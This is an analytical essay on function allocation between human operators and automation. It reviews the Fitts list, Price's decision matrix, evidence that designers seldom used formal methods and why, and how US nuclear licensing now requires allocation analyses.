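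A team that carefully divided the work in a cockpit but never considered the ground crew would not have met this demanding standard. Pulliam and colleagues accepted that designers sometimes got good results by thinking intuitively about users or by drawing on their own experience of operating the equipment. The search therefore suggests that designers neglected a formal procedure, but they may still have thought about how to divide work between people and machines.

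Price and Pulliam do not say how many procurements they searched, and a count of zero is weaker evidence if the sample was small. If a quarter of all military projects had used a systematic method, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. A sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one, but if only one project in twenty had used such a method, it would include none about a fifth of the time. The search is therefore good evidence that systematic allocation was not normal practice, but weaker evidence that nobody did it.

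Allocation was also only a small part of what the Defense Department had asked about. The project's first report, *The Contribution of Human Factors in Military System Development* (Price, Fiorello and colleagues, 1980), dealt with methods for assessing what human factors work contributes. *A Review of Major Issues Relating to Human-Machine Integration* (Price, Sawyer and Kidd, 1983) describes the aim of the whole project as helping procurement managers make better use of such work. Researchers who had set out to study allocation might have found more, for example by asking designers about analyses they had never written up.

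Price and Pulliam say they could not find a case, but in the same paper they list as a lesson the stronger claim that "there has been no successful system-wide use" of an allocation method. A year later, Pulliam and colleagues returned to the more careful claim that no such case had turned up in the literature.

BioTechnology had an interest in the result. It recommended developing better allocation tools, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later paid it to develop some. But the existing methods included the model that Price had helped write for NASA in 1968, so he was also reporting that his own earlier work had not been widely adopted.

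Military designers may have neglected allocation simply because they neglected most work on the human side of a system. Price and colleagues reviewed 72 reports and articles about military procurement, along with ten books. Some of the critics they read complained that early analyses rarely gave accurate figures for the people a new system would need, and that these figures rarely became requirements for contractors. In the Army, officials often postponed or waived the planning that should have supplied them. If designers treated other human requirements this way, their failure to allocate functions doesn't tell us much about the quality of the allocation methods. (Price and colleagues chose documents for their relevance and likely influence, so the review cannot show how common each failing was.)

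Most of the elaborate methods were also unfinished or short of data, as Price and Pulliam had found. Designers could hardly use unfinished methods, which partly explains the lack of recorded use. Price and Pulliam added that most allocation methods helped with tasks that require physical coordination but not with the mental work that matters most in nuclear plants and aerospace.

### The Air Force panel

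Pulliam and colleagues support their finding with a similar one from a study of automation in combat aircraft by the Air Force Studies Board, a group of outside advisers at the National Research Council. They attribute it to a NASA workshop in August 1982, where Robert Hennessy of the Council presented the study. His slides are in the workshop's proceedings, *Space Human Factors*. The panel found that designers had no systematic and widely applied way of dividing functions between the pilot and automatic systems. It also found no criterion for weighing the cost of automating a function against the improvement in combat performance.

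The correct origin makes this better evidence. The lists of panel members include nobody from BioTechnology, so a separate group reached a similar conclusion. Some members worked for McDonnell Aircraft, General Dynamics and Hughes Aircraft, and were in a good position to know how companies designed fighters. But the panel gave an expert opinion and did not count projects. One company could have used a good method for years without making it "widely applied". Von Tiesenhausen's complaint about space stations, from the same year, was also an expert opinion.

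The panel still had to recommend what to automate, and its approach is an example of how experienced people proceed without an accepted method. Its members listed a fighter's systems and marked each pair that a pilot has to use at the same time. They then plotted each system's estimated importance against how many others it overlapped with. From this chart they sorted the systems by whether they needed a better design, automation, both or neither. Flight control, propulsion and weapons delivery came first among the systems they thought ready for automation.

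This chart has an advantage over Price's decision matrix because it accounts for what the pilot is doing at the same moment, which Price's matrix leaves to a later check. But the chart does not rate how well a machine would perform, so the panel needed other grounds for deciding that automation would help. The panel also wrote more than 30 guidelines, including advice to consider automating routine tasks and to allow for different pilots' styles.

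In 1962, eleven years after the list, its main author, Fitts, described something close to economic allocation. In a remark included in Hennessy's slides, he said the choice between components usually depended less on which would do a better job than on which would do "an adequate job for less money", with less weight, power or maintenance.

### What naval designers used

The most direct evidence about designers' habits comes from a 1997 article by Older, Waterson and Clegg, the Sheffield psychologists whose later method begins with the organisation of the work. They reviewed the methods in the research literature and those that designers of naval systems used in practice. They described the conditions of naval work, listed the requirements that an allocation method should meet there, and judged both sets of methods against that list. This also let them compare the two sets with each other.

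*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that Older and colleagues found the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. At the time of that finding, the list was 46 years old and researchers had been criticising it for more than 30 years.

BioTechnology searched for a case in which designers had worked through a whole system in an orderly way and found none, whereas Older and colleagues asked which techniques designers used at all. Both results could be right if designers consulted a list, or something like one, when a particular decision seemed difficult, and otherwise decided on engineering grounds.

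It is also unclear what counts as "using" the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain the allocations engineers already make, and they think critics have misread it as a tool for designers. In their view, it captures the main pattern, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better. Fuld had argued in 2000 that function allocation as a whole was a useful theory but not a practical method. Suppose a naval engineer gives radar tracking to a computer because the computer is faster. When a researcher asks about methods, the engineer agrees that this resembles the Fitts list. The researcher records a use of the list, although the engineer would have made the same decision without it.

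The finding is therefore compatible with designers having hardly any method. It gives good reason to think that the elaborate procedures had not replaced simple comparison, at least in naval work. The evidence comes from a single field and from practitioners' own accounts, collected by researchers who also proposed methods themselves.

De Winter and Dodou also counted how many publications cited the list each year, and found that researchers were still citing it six decades after it appeared. These citations are a poor measure of how much designers used the list, because many come from its critics. De Winter and Dodou note that almost any study of function allocation begins by discussing the 1951 report, often to criticise it.

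### The NATO reviews

The NATO study group that found mostly ordinal measurement in allocation techniques also reviewed the other techniques that human factors specialists in several countries used to analyse military systems. Beevis and Essens report that the group judged function allocation techniques to be the weakest class. The techniques reportedly used in design projects were limited in scope and detail, and those that researchers recommended had not matured in two decades.

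The group compared allocation with other kinds of human factors analysis and found a problem specific to allocation, which is some evidence against the suspicion that military designers simply neglected all such analysis. Some designers did allocate functions, since the group criticised techniques from real projects.

NATO then held a workshop on improving allocation. The participants agreed that designers needed to allocate functions, but they doubted that the available techniques were mature. They discussed improvements to existing techniques and many factors designers should consider, but no new techniques. They thought the basic approach had not changed significantly in three decades. Those decades include all of BioTechnology's work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the hypothetical-deductive procedure had evidently not changed how most of them saw the field.

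Later publications are weaker evidence of what designers do. Dickerson and colleagues (2025) counted the kinds of method in the literature, which depend on what researchers choose to write about. In *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013), Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd were still urging designers to make allocation an explicit stage of development. This suggests that it was not yet routine, but the evidence is only indirect. Nuclear licensing, where a regulator reviews the analysis, is the main exception.

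### Engineers and their function models

Engineers outside the military also tend to learn similar methods as students but not use them at work. A team has to identify functions before it can allocate them, and many engineering students learn to do this by drawing a formal function model, a diagram of everything a product must do and how those functions depend on one another. *Making function modeling practically usable* (Tomiyama, van Beek and colleagues, 2013) observed that practising engineers seldom draw one.

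The researchers drew on seven periods of contact with companies, each from one month to two years long. The companies made medical equipment, precision machinery, material-handling systems and information equipment. In some cases a researcher worked inside the development team, and in others the researchers only observed or analysed the company's data. Engineers talked about functions all the time, usually in short phrases with a verb and a noun, and wrote them down when analysing possible failures or comparing value with cost. But most projects improved an existing product without changing its basic arrangement of functions, so the engineers saw little need to draw a model of that arrangement.

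Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that engineers thought they already knew how to model functions, expected no benefit from doing it formally, or found that the models quickly became too large to handle. They warn that their observations are not universal conclusions. Four of the seven cases involved information equipment, and the researchers had gone into the companies to study other subjects, such as how engineers design a system's overall structure.

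They also noticed that engineers wrote descriptions of requirements, including functional ones, for certification, formal reviews and communication with outside teams, but the core development team made little use of these descriptions afterwards. Counting such documents would therefore greatly overstate uptake. The same could happen with function allocation when a military standard or a regulator requires a report on it.

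Engineers' own accounts of their methods can also be misleading. *That which is not form* (Eckert, 2013) describes interviews with six engineers at a manufacturer of building tools in central Europe. They said they built abstract functional models from the top down, in the style of a classic German textbook. When the interviewer asked for an example, none offered one. It gradually emerged that they had tried several times, got stuck and given up. If naval designers answered Older and colleagues in the same way, they used allocation methods less than the survey suggests.

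But researchers can also miss methods that engineers use. Eckert reports that engineers at Rolls-Royce, the aircraft engine maker, had long used ordinary presentation software to draw diagrams of the useful and harmful effects that parts have on one another. Outsiders learned of this because researchers worked closely with the company. A defence contractor with a good way of allocating functions would have less reason than a university to publish it, and might not be allowed to. Price and colleagues, for instance, used no classified material in their 1983 review.

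Rolls-Royce's experience also shows that engineers will adopt a functional method under the right conditions. The diagrams became much more widely used after researchers at Cambridge University worked with the company to develop diagramming software. Rolls-Royce made the software part of its official processes, trained its staff and appointed people to promote it. Those engineers were analysing machine parts, so the case is only an analogy for allocating work to people.

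### Did the methods improve designs?

Even if every designer had used these methods, the resulting systems might have been no better. The best evidence would come from having several teams design the same control room, some with a method and some without, and then having operators try out the results. None of the trials by the methods' developers made this comparison. The trials at Grand Tower and Iskraemeco both started from an existing allocation, and the Sheffield workshop had no second group designing the same naval system without the method.

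De Winter and Dodou point out that researchers tend to judge an allocation method by how many requirements it meets, as Older and colleagues did. A method that considers workload, cost and job satisfaction will then score better than one that considers only speed, but a designer could consider all three and still leave an operator with an impossible job. De Winter and Dodou also think judging methods this way encourages researchers to add variables until a method is too complicated or specialised for general use.

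Other researchers have tested their models only in laboratories. In 2008, Wu and colleagues published a model that spaces out the messages a car shows its driver. It estimates workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, then calculates how long to wait before the next message. De Winter and Dodou doubt that the calculations would hold on a real road, where many other things affect the driver. They also mention a specialised model for a ground collision avoidance system that was tried on fighter aircraft. Success there would be evidence about that one warning system, but not about a general procedure for dividing all the work of a cockpit between pilot and machine.

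Eckert describes a case from the tool manufacturer in which engineers developing an innovative screw made progress on a problem only after they systematically analyzed which surfaces performed each function, such as cutting or displacing material. The functional method plausibly helped, even though engineers at this company had given up on the textbook models. But nobody knows whether they would have solved the problem anyway with more time, and because a screw has no operator, the case did not involve allocating functions between people and machines.

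Good designs can also emerge without any formal method. Pulliam and colleagues give the car as an example. Early cars were awkward to drive, but by the 1920s their controls were arranged much as they still were in 1983. Several hundred manufacturers had put thousands of models on the road over about 30 years. A new model took only 6 to 18 months to go from idea to road test, and the designers drove cars themselves, so they could correct a poor division of work between driver and machine in the next model.

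Pulliam and colleagues argue that designers of nuclear plants cannot rely on trial and error, because the plants take years to build, each is partly unique, and the designers never operate them. Dearden, in *Allocation of Function in early systems design*, a project sponsored by the defence company BAE Systems, describes the same difficulty in other complex systems. After making a design decision, designers may wait many years and spend millions of pounds before they can first evaluate it in a simulation or prototype. This is a good argument that such designers need something to replace trial and error, but it does not show that a matrix or a 19-step procedure is an adequate replacement.

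The long delays and the variation between teams also make the methods hard to test. Eckert gave 20 graduate engineers the same existing product and the same instructions to identify its functions, and they produced a range of breakdowns. Two teams could therefore follow the same allocation method faithfully and reach different results because they started from different lists of functions.

Suppose operators miss an average of 10 alarms in 100 in control rooms designed without a method and 8 in 100 in those designed with one, and that the figures vary between design teams with a standard deviation of 4. If researchers compared one team of each kind, the team without the method would do better about 36% of the time, even though the method helps. With 20 teams of each kind, the teams without the method would have the better average only about 6% of the time, but hardly anyone would pay for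 40 designs of the same control room.

The teams without the method would also need the same amount of time and the same mix of experts. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the procedure had helped or just the several extra weeks of thinking about operators. If the nuclear industry had neglected allocation as badly as Pulliam and colleagues thought, even an unstructured discussion among the same people might have produced much of the improvement.

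The participants in the NATO workshop recommended the more practical step of testing each allocation as early as possible with computer simulations, rapid prototypes or trials in which people operate a simulated system. Designers can then find out that an operator has too much to do in an emergency while there is still time to change the allocation, whether they made it with Price's matrix, the Fitts list or no method at all. Such tests cannot show whether a method is generally worth using, because there is no rival design to compare.

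## Why did designers pass the methods over?

Researchers and practitioners have offered at least six reasons why designers mostly ignored the matrices and procedures. They disagree about whether designers would have used better methods, or whether function allocation was a mistaken idea from the start.

### Fuld's complaint

Robert Fuld, a human factors engineer who had worked on nuclear plants, published *The Fiction of Function Allocation* in the magazine *Ergonomics in Design* in 1993. According to *The Future of Function Allocation* (Hancock and Scallen, 1996), Fuld drew on his own experience to argue that formal allocation was problematic and frustrating in practical design. Many major textbooks still championed it.

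Fuld returned to the subject in 2000 and concluded that function allocation "is a useful theory but not a practical method" (quoted in De Winter and Dodou). A theory of allocation only has to explain why people do some of the work and machines do the rest, whereas a method has to tell designers what to do next, within their budget, and lead them to an allocation they would not have chosen anyway. An analyst can study a finished control room and explain convincingly why a machine holds the tank level and a person diagnoses the faults, but designers working before the room exists might never reach that arrangement by rating functions.

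Fuld's testimony carries some weight because it comes from practice, but it is one engineer's experience. A procedure can be frustrating because it is bad, because the schedule is too short, or because the other engineers don't want to hear the results.

Hancock and Scallen replied three years later. The criticism did not surprise them, but the lack of a response worried them. If silence meant consent, they wrote, the field seemed to agree that function allocation had failed. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, since a textbook author who disagreed could ignore a magazine article. But the obvious rebuttal would have been a list of projects in which the methods had worked, and nobody had offered one.

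Hancock and Scallen wanted to keep allocation but make it dynamic, with functions moving between people and machines during operation, as navigation does on Inagaki's airliner. A letter in *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (Hancock and Scallen, 1997) agreed that this was far superior to a fixed allocation for complex systems, but complained that the article had not settled who would trigger the change. This gap is serious because designers must now allocate the triggering as well. A pilot who is too busy to fly the aircraft may also be too busy to hand it over, and a machine that takes over by itself may surprise the pilot. Dynamic allocation suits changing work better than a fixed division, but it gives a designer in Fuld's position even more to analyse.

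In 1997 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the main professional body in the field, held a debate on whether anyone could ever allocate functions "on a rational basis". Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998), in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*, report that Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that nobody could, while David Woods and Hancock argued the opposite. Price was co-chair. He commented at the end, as did Alphonse Chapanis, who had helped write the 1951 report. (Speakers in staged debates don't always argue what they believe. Five years later, Woods was urging designers to stop asking who does what.)

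### Six reasons and what they predict

Each of the six reasons leads to a different expectation about where designers would use the methods.

| Proposed reason | What to expect if it is the main one |
| --- | --- |
| Data on human performance did not exist | Designers use the methods more where good data exist |
| Equipment and precedent settle the allocation first | Designers use them more for wholly new systems than for revised ones |
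| Designers know too little early in a project | Designers use them more for revised systems than for wholly new ones |
| Functions interact | Designers use them for self-contained equipment and avoid them for tightly connected systems |
| Nobody owns the decision | A company that designs and runs its own system uses them more than a chain of contractors does |
| The effort brings its user no return | Use rises when a customer or regulator pays for the analysis or insists on it |

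Neither BioTechnology's search of military projects nor the survey of naval designers made these comparisons, so the evidence for each reason is less direct.

### Missing data

Price himself explained in 1985 that the methods relied on data designers did not have, on how well people would perform in a system nobody had built yet. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he wrote. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, quoted him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and thought his forecast still held more than 65 years after the Fitts list. They could not imagine their field finding the resources to prove it wrong.

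Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that more data would be enough. Their evidence concerns levels of automation, which are scales that rank how much of a job the machine does. Researchers hoped these scales would let designers predict how operators would perform at each level. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, but in 14 of them all the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning took the other four and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators. In normal running, performance on the main task improved with more automation in one experiment, got worse in another, and showed no relation to the level of automation in the remaining three.

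The pattern mostly disappeared in these five experiments, which studied experienced people in realistic work. If a shortage of facts were the whole problem, such studies should have sharpened the predictions. Five experiments on different jobs can't prove that no useful pattern exists, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that Jordan was right in 1963, when he wrote that if a discipline is stuck in a dead end despite hard work, its concepts are probably at fault rather than a lack of facts.

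The missing data also do not explain why naval designers kept using the Fitts list, since the list needs data too, as Sheridan had pointed out. Designers could apply the list by guessing, but they could have done the same with Price's matrix, whose developers expected them to rely on judgment. The shortage made the methods less accurate but probably did not stop many designers from trying them.

### Too early and too late

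Beevis and Essens describe allocation as an integral part of putting a design together, so designers allocate functions whether or not they use a method. They may do it simply by choosing equipment. In one experiment, ten system designers thought aloud while they divided mental work between people and computers in three production-planning scenarios. They settled on an automation technology in their first deliberations and then treated allocation as the problem of applying it, although the usual advice is to analyse what users need before choosing any technology. The study was small, but it recorded what designers were thinking as they worked, whereas most of the evidence comes from what they said afterwards.

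Designers could avoid this by applying a method before they choose the equipment, but at that stage they know very little about how the system will behave. Dearden wanted techniques for comparing proposals at the very start, because early choices may be hard to revise once a project has spent a lot of money and effort. Suppose a team is designing a ship's engine room. In the second month it can still choose any pump controller, but it can't tell how many alarms each one will raise. By the thirtieth month it has a prototype and can count the alarms, but the shipyard has already bought the controllers. The managers may then decide that it is cheaper to train the crew to cope with the alarms than to replace the controllers.

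In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, Hancock and Scallen argued that designers never know enough about the situation, at any stage of the design process, to describe every task in the terms a Fitts list requires. If so, even the team with the prototype could not complete the ratings, because the crew will meet situations that never arose with the prototype.

Precedent and ignorance are easy to confuse because both lead designers to skip the analysis. Revised products help separate the two, because engineers improving an existing machine already know a great deal about it, so ignorance should not hold them back. Tomiyama and colleagues found that these engineers still seldom drew function models, because they saw little need to question an arrangement they had inherited. This supports precedent as the explanation, although drawing a function model is only a first step towards allocating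 functions.

### Work that changes when it moves

Functions also affect one another. When a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls the engines, each can disturb the other. When the throttle changes the speed, the pitch also changes, and the pilot has to correct it. A designer who had rated "control the pitch" and "control the speed" separately might have missed this extra work. With 300 functions, similar to the several hundred decisions that Pulliam and colleagues expected, there are 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs to consider. The team has to find the pairs that matter, although most won't.

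Interactions of this kind make a method laborious, but not useless. Pulliam and colleagues had a test for the combined load on the crew, and simulation can reveal many other conflicts.

Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a deeper objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a common nickname for Fitts-style lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation changes the work it takes over, and that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare. The ratings, however precise, therefore describe work that will no longer exist once the machine is in place. Dekker and Woods conclude that developers should work out how to make automated systems good team players instead of asking who does what.

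Satellite navigation is a simple example. Before it existed, a designer might have compared how well drivers and computers find a route, and given the job to the computer. But that comparison would have rated drivers on the wrong skill, reading maps. Drivers with satellite navigation have to enter the right address, notice when the route makes no sense and cope when the signal fails, perhaps in a town they have never seen on a map.

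*The ironies of human factors* (2025) links the comparison between people and machines to the aims of the whole field. It argues that human engineering set out from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they worked with, through training, design and automation. De Winter and Dodou think such criticism is unfair to the 1951 report, because the human half of its list consists of things machines could not do at the time.

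Wright, Dearden and Fields made a related argument from two case studies of people at work in *Function allocation: a perspective from studies of work practice* (2000). One shows a gap between the abstract functions that designers allocate and what people have to do to make those functions work. The other shows people's practices and their technology changing together, until a function that designers allocated early no longer means what it did.

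Suppose a warehouse replaces a clerk's handwritten record of deliveries with a scanner. The listed function is "record the delivery", and the scanner does it faster. But while writing, the clerk also chatted to the driver and learned that the next lorry would be late, which nobody had listed as a function. A year later, the manager starts using the scanner's exact times to fine late suppliers, so drivers begin to argue about when the clerk scans each box. When the designers compared the two methods on speed and accuracy, they did not consider who would win such disputes.

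The warehouse could have found out about the chats by watching the clerk for a day before buying the scanner, but it could hardly have predicted the fines. Wright, Dearden and Fields's first case is therefore a reason to study existing work more closely, and their second is a reason to expect to revise the allocation after people have used the system. Dekker and Woods's objection is strongest for the second kind of change. A researcher could test how common such changes are by comparing a project's original list of functions with what its operators are doing two years later. The critics have exaggerated if nearly everything important was already on the list, but if much of it is new, no early allocation could have been complete.

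The critics may be right about how the methods would have performed, but that may not explain why designers never started using them. A flaw in a method explains why people would give it up after trying it, and BioTechnology could not find anyone who had tried one across a whole system. Most designers therefore can't have rejected the methods because of disappointing results.

Jamieson and Skraaning report two groups of practitioners who tried a formal scheme and lost faith in it. Several airlines first defined levels of automation in their policies as a strict hierarchy. After training and flying with them, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or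 six meetings reviewing levels of automation. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

The silence in one room is weak evidence, and levels of automation are only one way to describe an allocation. The airlines are better evidence because they changed their policies after real use. However, SAE, the engineering standards body, did adopt six levels for automated driving. Its scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both take over part of the driving. An agreed vocabulary can be useful to carmakers and regulators even if engineers can't use it to decide which functions to automate.

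### Who does the work and who benefits

On a large project, one company may choose the equipment, another may build the controls and a third may write the training. Each can reasonably assume that the operator's job as a whole is someone else's responsibility. Two proposals would make someone responsible for dividing the work between people and machines. Pulliam and colleagues wanted a chairperson with the power to decide, and *Function allocation in complex systems* urges the people who commission and pay for a system to take part.

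Giving someone clear responsibility for an allocation may improve it, but that person might still not choose a formal method. The early carmakers, for example, were responsible for whole cars and relied on trial and error.

The cost and the benefit also tend to fall on different people. Suppose an allocation study costs a contractor $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of preventing a fault that would later cost the plant's owner $2 million. The study is worth $200,000 to the owner, but a contractor working for a fixed price is $50,000 worse off. Even if the study prevents the fault, the contractor can't prove that the fault would otherwise have happened. Nuclear licensing changes this calculation, because a regulator can refuse approval to an applicant who has not done the analysis.

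Effort is also the best explanation of why designers preferred the Fitts list to its successors. A designer can run through the list's eleven statements in a few minutes, while step 11 of the 1983 procedure alone has 19 smaller steps for each function. The other reasons don't explain the preference, because they apply to the list at least as much. It too needs data that designers don't have, treats functions separately and assumes that work stays the same when a machine takes it over. Effort is a weaker explanation of why designers seldom made even a quick systematic pass through a whole system. The influence of equipment and precedent explains that better, because engineers won't look for an allocation method if they believe they have no decision to make.

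The claim that effort was the main obstacle is an inference from which methods designers used. Researchers could check it by asking designers how long an analysis took and whether it changed anything, or by offering project teams a free analyst. If the teams still ignored the results, the claim would be wrong.

### The case for repair

Many researchers accept much of the criticism and still want to keep function allocation. Lintern, in *Work-focused analysis and design*, agrees that the critics raise real issues but warns that their remedies could cripple the discipline if widely adopted. According to De Winter and Dodou, his reason is that engineers won't take human factors specialists seriously if those specialists lose interest in who does what. This is a strong practical point, because "make the valve a good team player" doesn't help an engineer decide whether to put a motor on a valve.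 Sheridan similarly complained that nobody had yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms.

Other defenders have changed what they expect a method to do. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reports that Roth and colleagues reviewed the methods in 2019 and concluded that allocation is really about exploring the trade-offs between different ways of dividing work. A team following this advice would draw up several allocations and compare their advantages and drawbacks, including their effects on jobs and trust. This partly answers Dekker and Woods's objection, since the team can ask how the work would change under each option, though it still has to predict those changes.

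Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a 2025 review from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with two questions: is complete automation mandatory, and is it achievable? Unless the answer to both is yes, designers have to divide the work between people and machines.

Fixing one problem with these methods often makes another worse. Better data and checks on more interactions would make the ratings more reliable but the method more expensive. Specialists who are brought in earlier can influence the equipment but know less about the system, while a team that waits for a prototype has better information but less freedom to act on it. The NATO workshop's advice to build simulations and rapid prototypes early eases both timing problems, because it produces knowledge while changes are still cheap. But somebody has to pay for the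 simulation, and a contractor on a fixed price has no more reason to pay for that than for a matrix.

### Does the survival of the Fitts list show its merit?

De Winter and Dodou offer a more flattering explanation for the list's long life. They judge it as a scientific theory and think it meets all six of their criteria well: its assumptions are plausible, it agrees with what psychologists know, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems and it applies to new ones. In most automated systems, machines collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list suggests.

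Simplicity helps explain why people remember Fitts's list, but the list may also have lasted because it came first or because its critics keep citing it. In 1962, Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The claim that the list describes real systems needs checking, because other rules predict much the same pattern. Routine work is easier and often cheaper to automate, so engineers who automated whatever they could, or whatever saved money, would also leave people with diagnosis and planning. The list and these other rules lead to different choices when a machine is cheaper but worse. For example, many companies answer the telephone with an automated menu, although a receptionist would understand most callers better and a designer who followed the list literally would keep one.

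De Winter and Dodou could reply that they count cost as part of performance, along with precision, power and speed, so the menu is "better" and consistent with the list. But under that definition almost any allocation fits the list, because engineers seldom automate something unless the machine has some advantage. That makes the list hard to test, which is the criticism De Winter and Dodou make of theories of complementarity.

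They also argue that the list has held up over time. They concede that some of its eleven statements may no longer be valid, but they maintained in 2011 that people in highly automated systems still supplied the pattern recognition, inductive reasoning and improvisation. Software has since taken over much of the pattern recognition and inductive reasoning. Someone could update the entries and keep the rule of giving each function to whoever does it better, but the rule gives little guidance without the entries, and it is the part that Jordan objected to.

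A fairer test would use systems that the forecasters had not seen. One group would use the 1951 list to predict whether a person or a machine performs each function, and another would assume that engineers automate whatever is cheapest to automate. The researchers would score only the functions on which the two groups disagreed. If the predictions from the list were more accurate, it would deserve its reputation as a theory, but the test would not show whether the list helps anyone design a better control room.

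## Where did formal allocation take hold, and why there?

Nuclear licensing in the United States is the main exception to this record of disuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which paid for the 1983 procedure, now examines a company's allocation of functions before approving a new reactor design. Companies therefore write the analyses that designers elsewhere mostly skipped. It is much less clear that these analyses affect how work is divided between people and machines in the finished plant.

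### What the NRC examines

The NRC's human factors specialists carry out the review using the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), also called NUREG-0711. The model's 12 parts range from the make-up of the design team to the performance of operators once the plant is running. One part covers function allocation together with functional requirements analysis, which establishes what the plant has to accomplish.

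Suppose the function is removing heat from the reactor. The designers have to state its purpose and the conditions in which the plant needs it. They also have to say which readings would show that it is available, is operating, is achieving its purpose and can stop. They trace it down to the equipment and human actions involved, and choose a level of automation.

| Level | Who acts |
| --- | --- |
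| Manual control | People |
| Shared operation | Automation does some parts and people do the others |
| Operation by consent | Automation acts when people direct it to, under their close supervision |
| Operation by exception | Automation acts alone, except in predefined situations that need a person |
| Fully automatic | Automation, or a physical process that controls itself |

The applicant has to give a technical basis for every allocation. For example, if something must happen within seconds of a pump stopping, operators probably can't react in time, so the designers should automate it. They should give people the functions that need human judgment, and may give them others to keep them aware of the plant or prevent boredom. But the NRC also accepts existing practice, operating experience, regulatory requirements, technical feasibility and cost, and any one of these can be enough. An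 applicant can therefore keep an allocation because it worked in an earlier plant. This makes sense for safety, since a proven arrangement has fewer surprises, but it also lets an applicant pass the review by writing down reasons for a division of work it inherited.

Two of the criteria address weaknesses of the decision matrix. One requires applicants to consider people's duty to monitor automatic functions, notice failures and take over, as well as the functions people perform themselves. The other requires applicants to assess the operators' functions as a whole, because functions that are acceptable individually may interfere with each other.

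The 1983 report appears in the bibliography of this part of NUREG-0711. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the NRC, trace the guidance's main technical basis to a literature review that Price and two co-authors wrote at about the same time, and they doubt that methods from that period still suit modern control rooms. The NRC still wants applicants to use "a structured, documented methodology" that reflects human factors principles, but it lets them choose which one, so they don't have to use Price's matrix or the 19 steps.

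NUREG-0711 is guidance, so it does not bind applicants by itself. The binding rule behind it, which followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, requires control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. Applicants may depart from the guidance if they can justify their alternative, but they still need the NRC's approval.

### A plan for allocating functions

Applicants can submit either a report of their results or an implementation plan describing the method they intend to use. When the NRC published the first version of NUREG-0711 in 1994, it said it was reviewing the design process because the first companies to seek certification had not supplied detailed designs and because many human factors problems arise early. The NRC can still certify a design based on a plan, as long as later inspections and tests confirm that the company carried it out.

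Mitsubishi Heavy Industries took this route with the US-APWR, a large reactor for which it had requested certification at the end of 2007. Its *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* (2014) is about 50 pages long. The company first issued it in 2013 and revised it the following May. The NRC expects such a plan to set out the scope of the analysis, the information it will use, each step of the method and the form of the results. It also expects the steps to be detailed enough for knowledgeable engineers to get consistent results. The allocations go in a later report.

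By that date, Mitsubishi had been seeking approval for more than five years, and its engineers had already chosen the plant's main safety systems. An analysis made under this plan was therefore unlikely to change which of those systems worked automatically, though it could still have affected how operators supervised them. The changes Mitsubishi recorded in May 2014 were updated references, edits to the text to match them, and an editorial correction.

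Other companies wrote similar documents. General Electric's *ESBWR Functional Requirements Analysis Implementation Plan* (2007) states that the company supplied it to obtain NRC approval for another large reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted a report of its results in 2016.

### Adapting the method to new reactors

Small modular reactors are small enough to build largely in a factory, and operators may run several from one control room. Many designs rely less on operators than older plants do. They leave some of the work to passive safety features, which are engineered systems that use natural forces such as gravity, and some to inherent safety characteristics, which are properties of the reactor itself. For example, the nuclear reaction in many existing reactors slows down as the reactor gets hotter. An allocation method whose only options are "person" and "machine"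 has no obvious category for passive features or inherent characteristics.

In *Development of a Technical Basis and Guidance for Advanced SMR Function Allocation* (2013), Hugo, Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory began work on a replacement. They wanted designers to treat people and automation as a team with complementary strengths, and to have guidance that was easy to understand and act on. They kept the 1983 decision matrix but added work domain analysis, which maps a plant's purposes, functions and equipment before anyone decides who will do what.

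Hugo and colleagues had little current information about the new reactor designs, so they developed their framework on an older plant, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II. They compared its crew's responsibilities with those expected in a new reactor, in normal operation and in an emergency, and concluded that their analysis would provide a valid framework for the new reactors. This was a reasonable test of whether analysts could describe a plant in this way. But the older plant's functions had already been allocated, so the work, like the trial on Grand Tower, could not show whether the method helps designers allocate them.

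The NRC's staff faced a related problem because they had written NUREG-0711 with large conventional reactors in mind. In *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors*, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2021) examined eight small designs and proposed a more selective review. Reviewers would first choose the aspects of the plant that deserve attention, then the analyses to examine (such as function allocation), and finally the criteria for judging them. They would use only the parts of NUREG-0711 they needed.

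The regulations then moved in the other direction. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, took effect in April 2026. It is optional, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains, because developers can still use the older rules. But a company that applies for an operating licence under Part 53 has to submit a function allocation. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, it must describe how the designers will assign safety functions to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics. (Active features, such as pumps, need power or a signal.)

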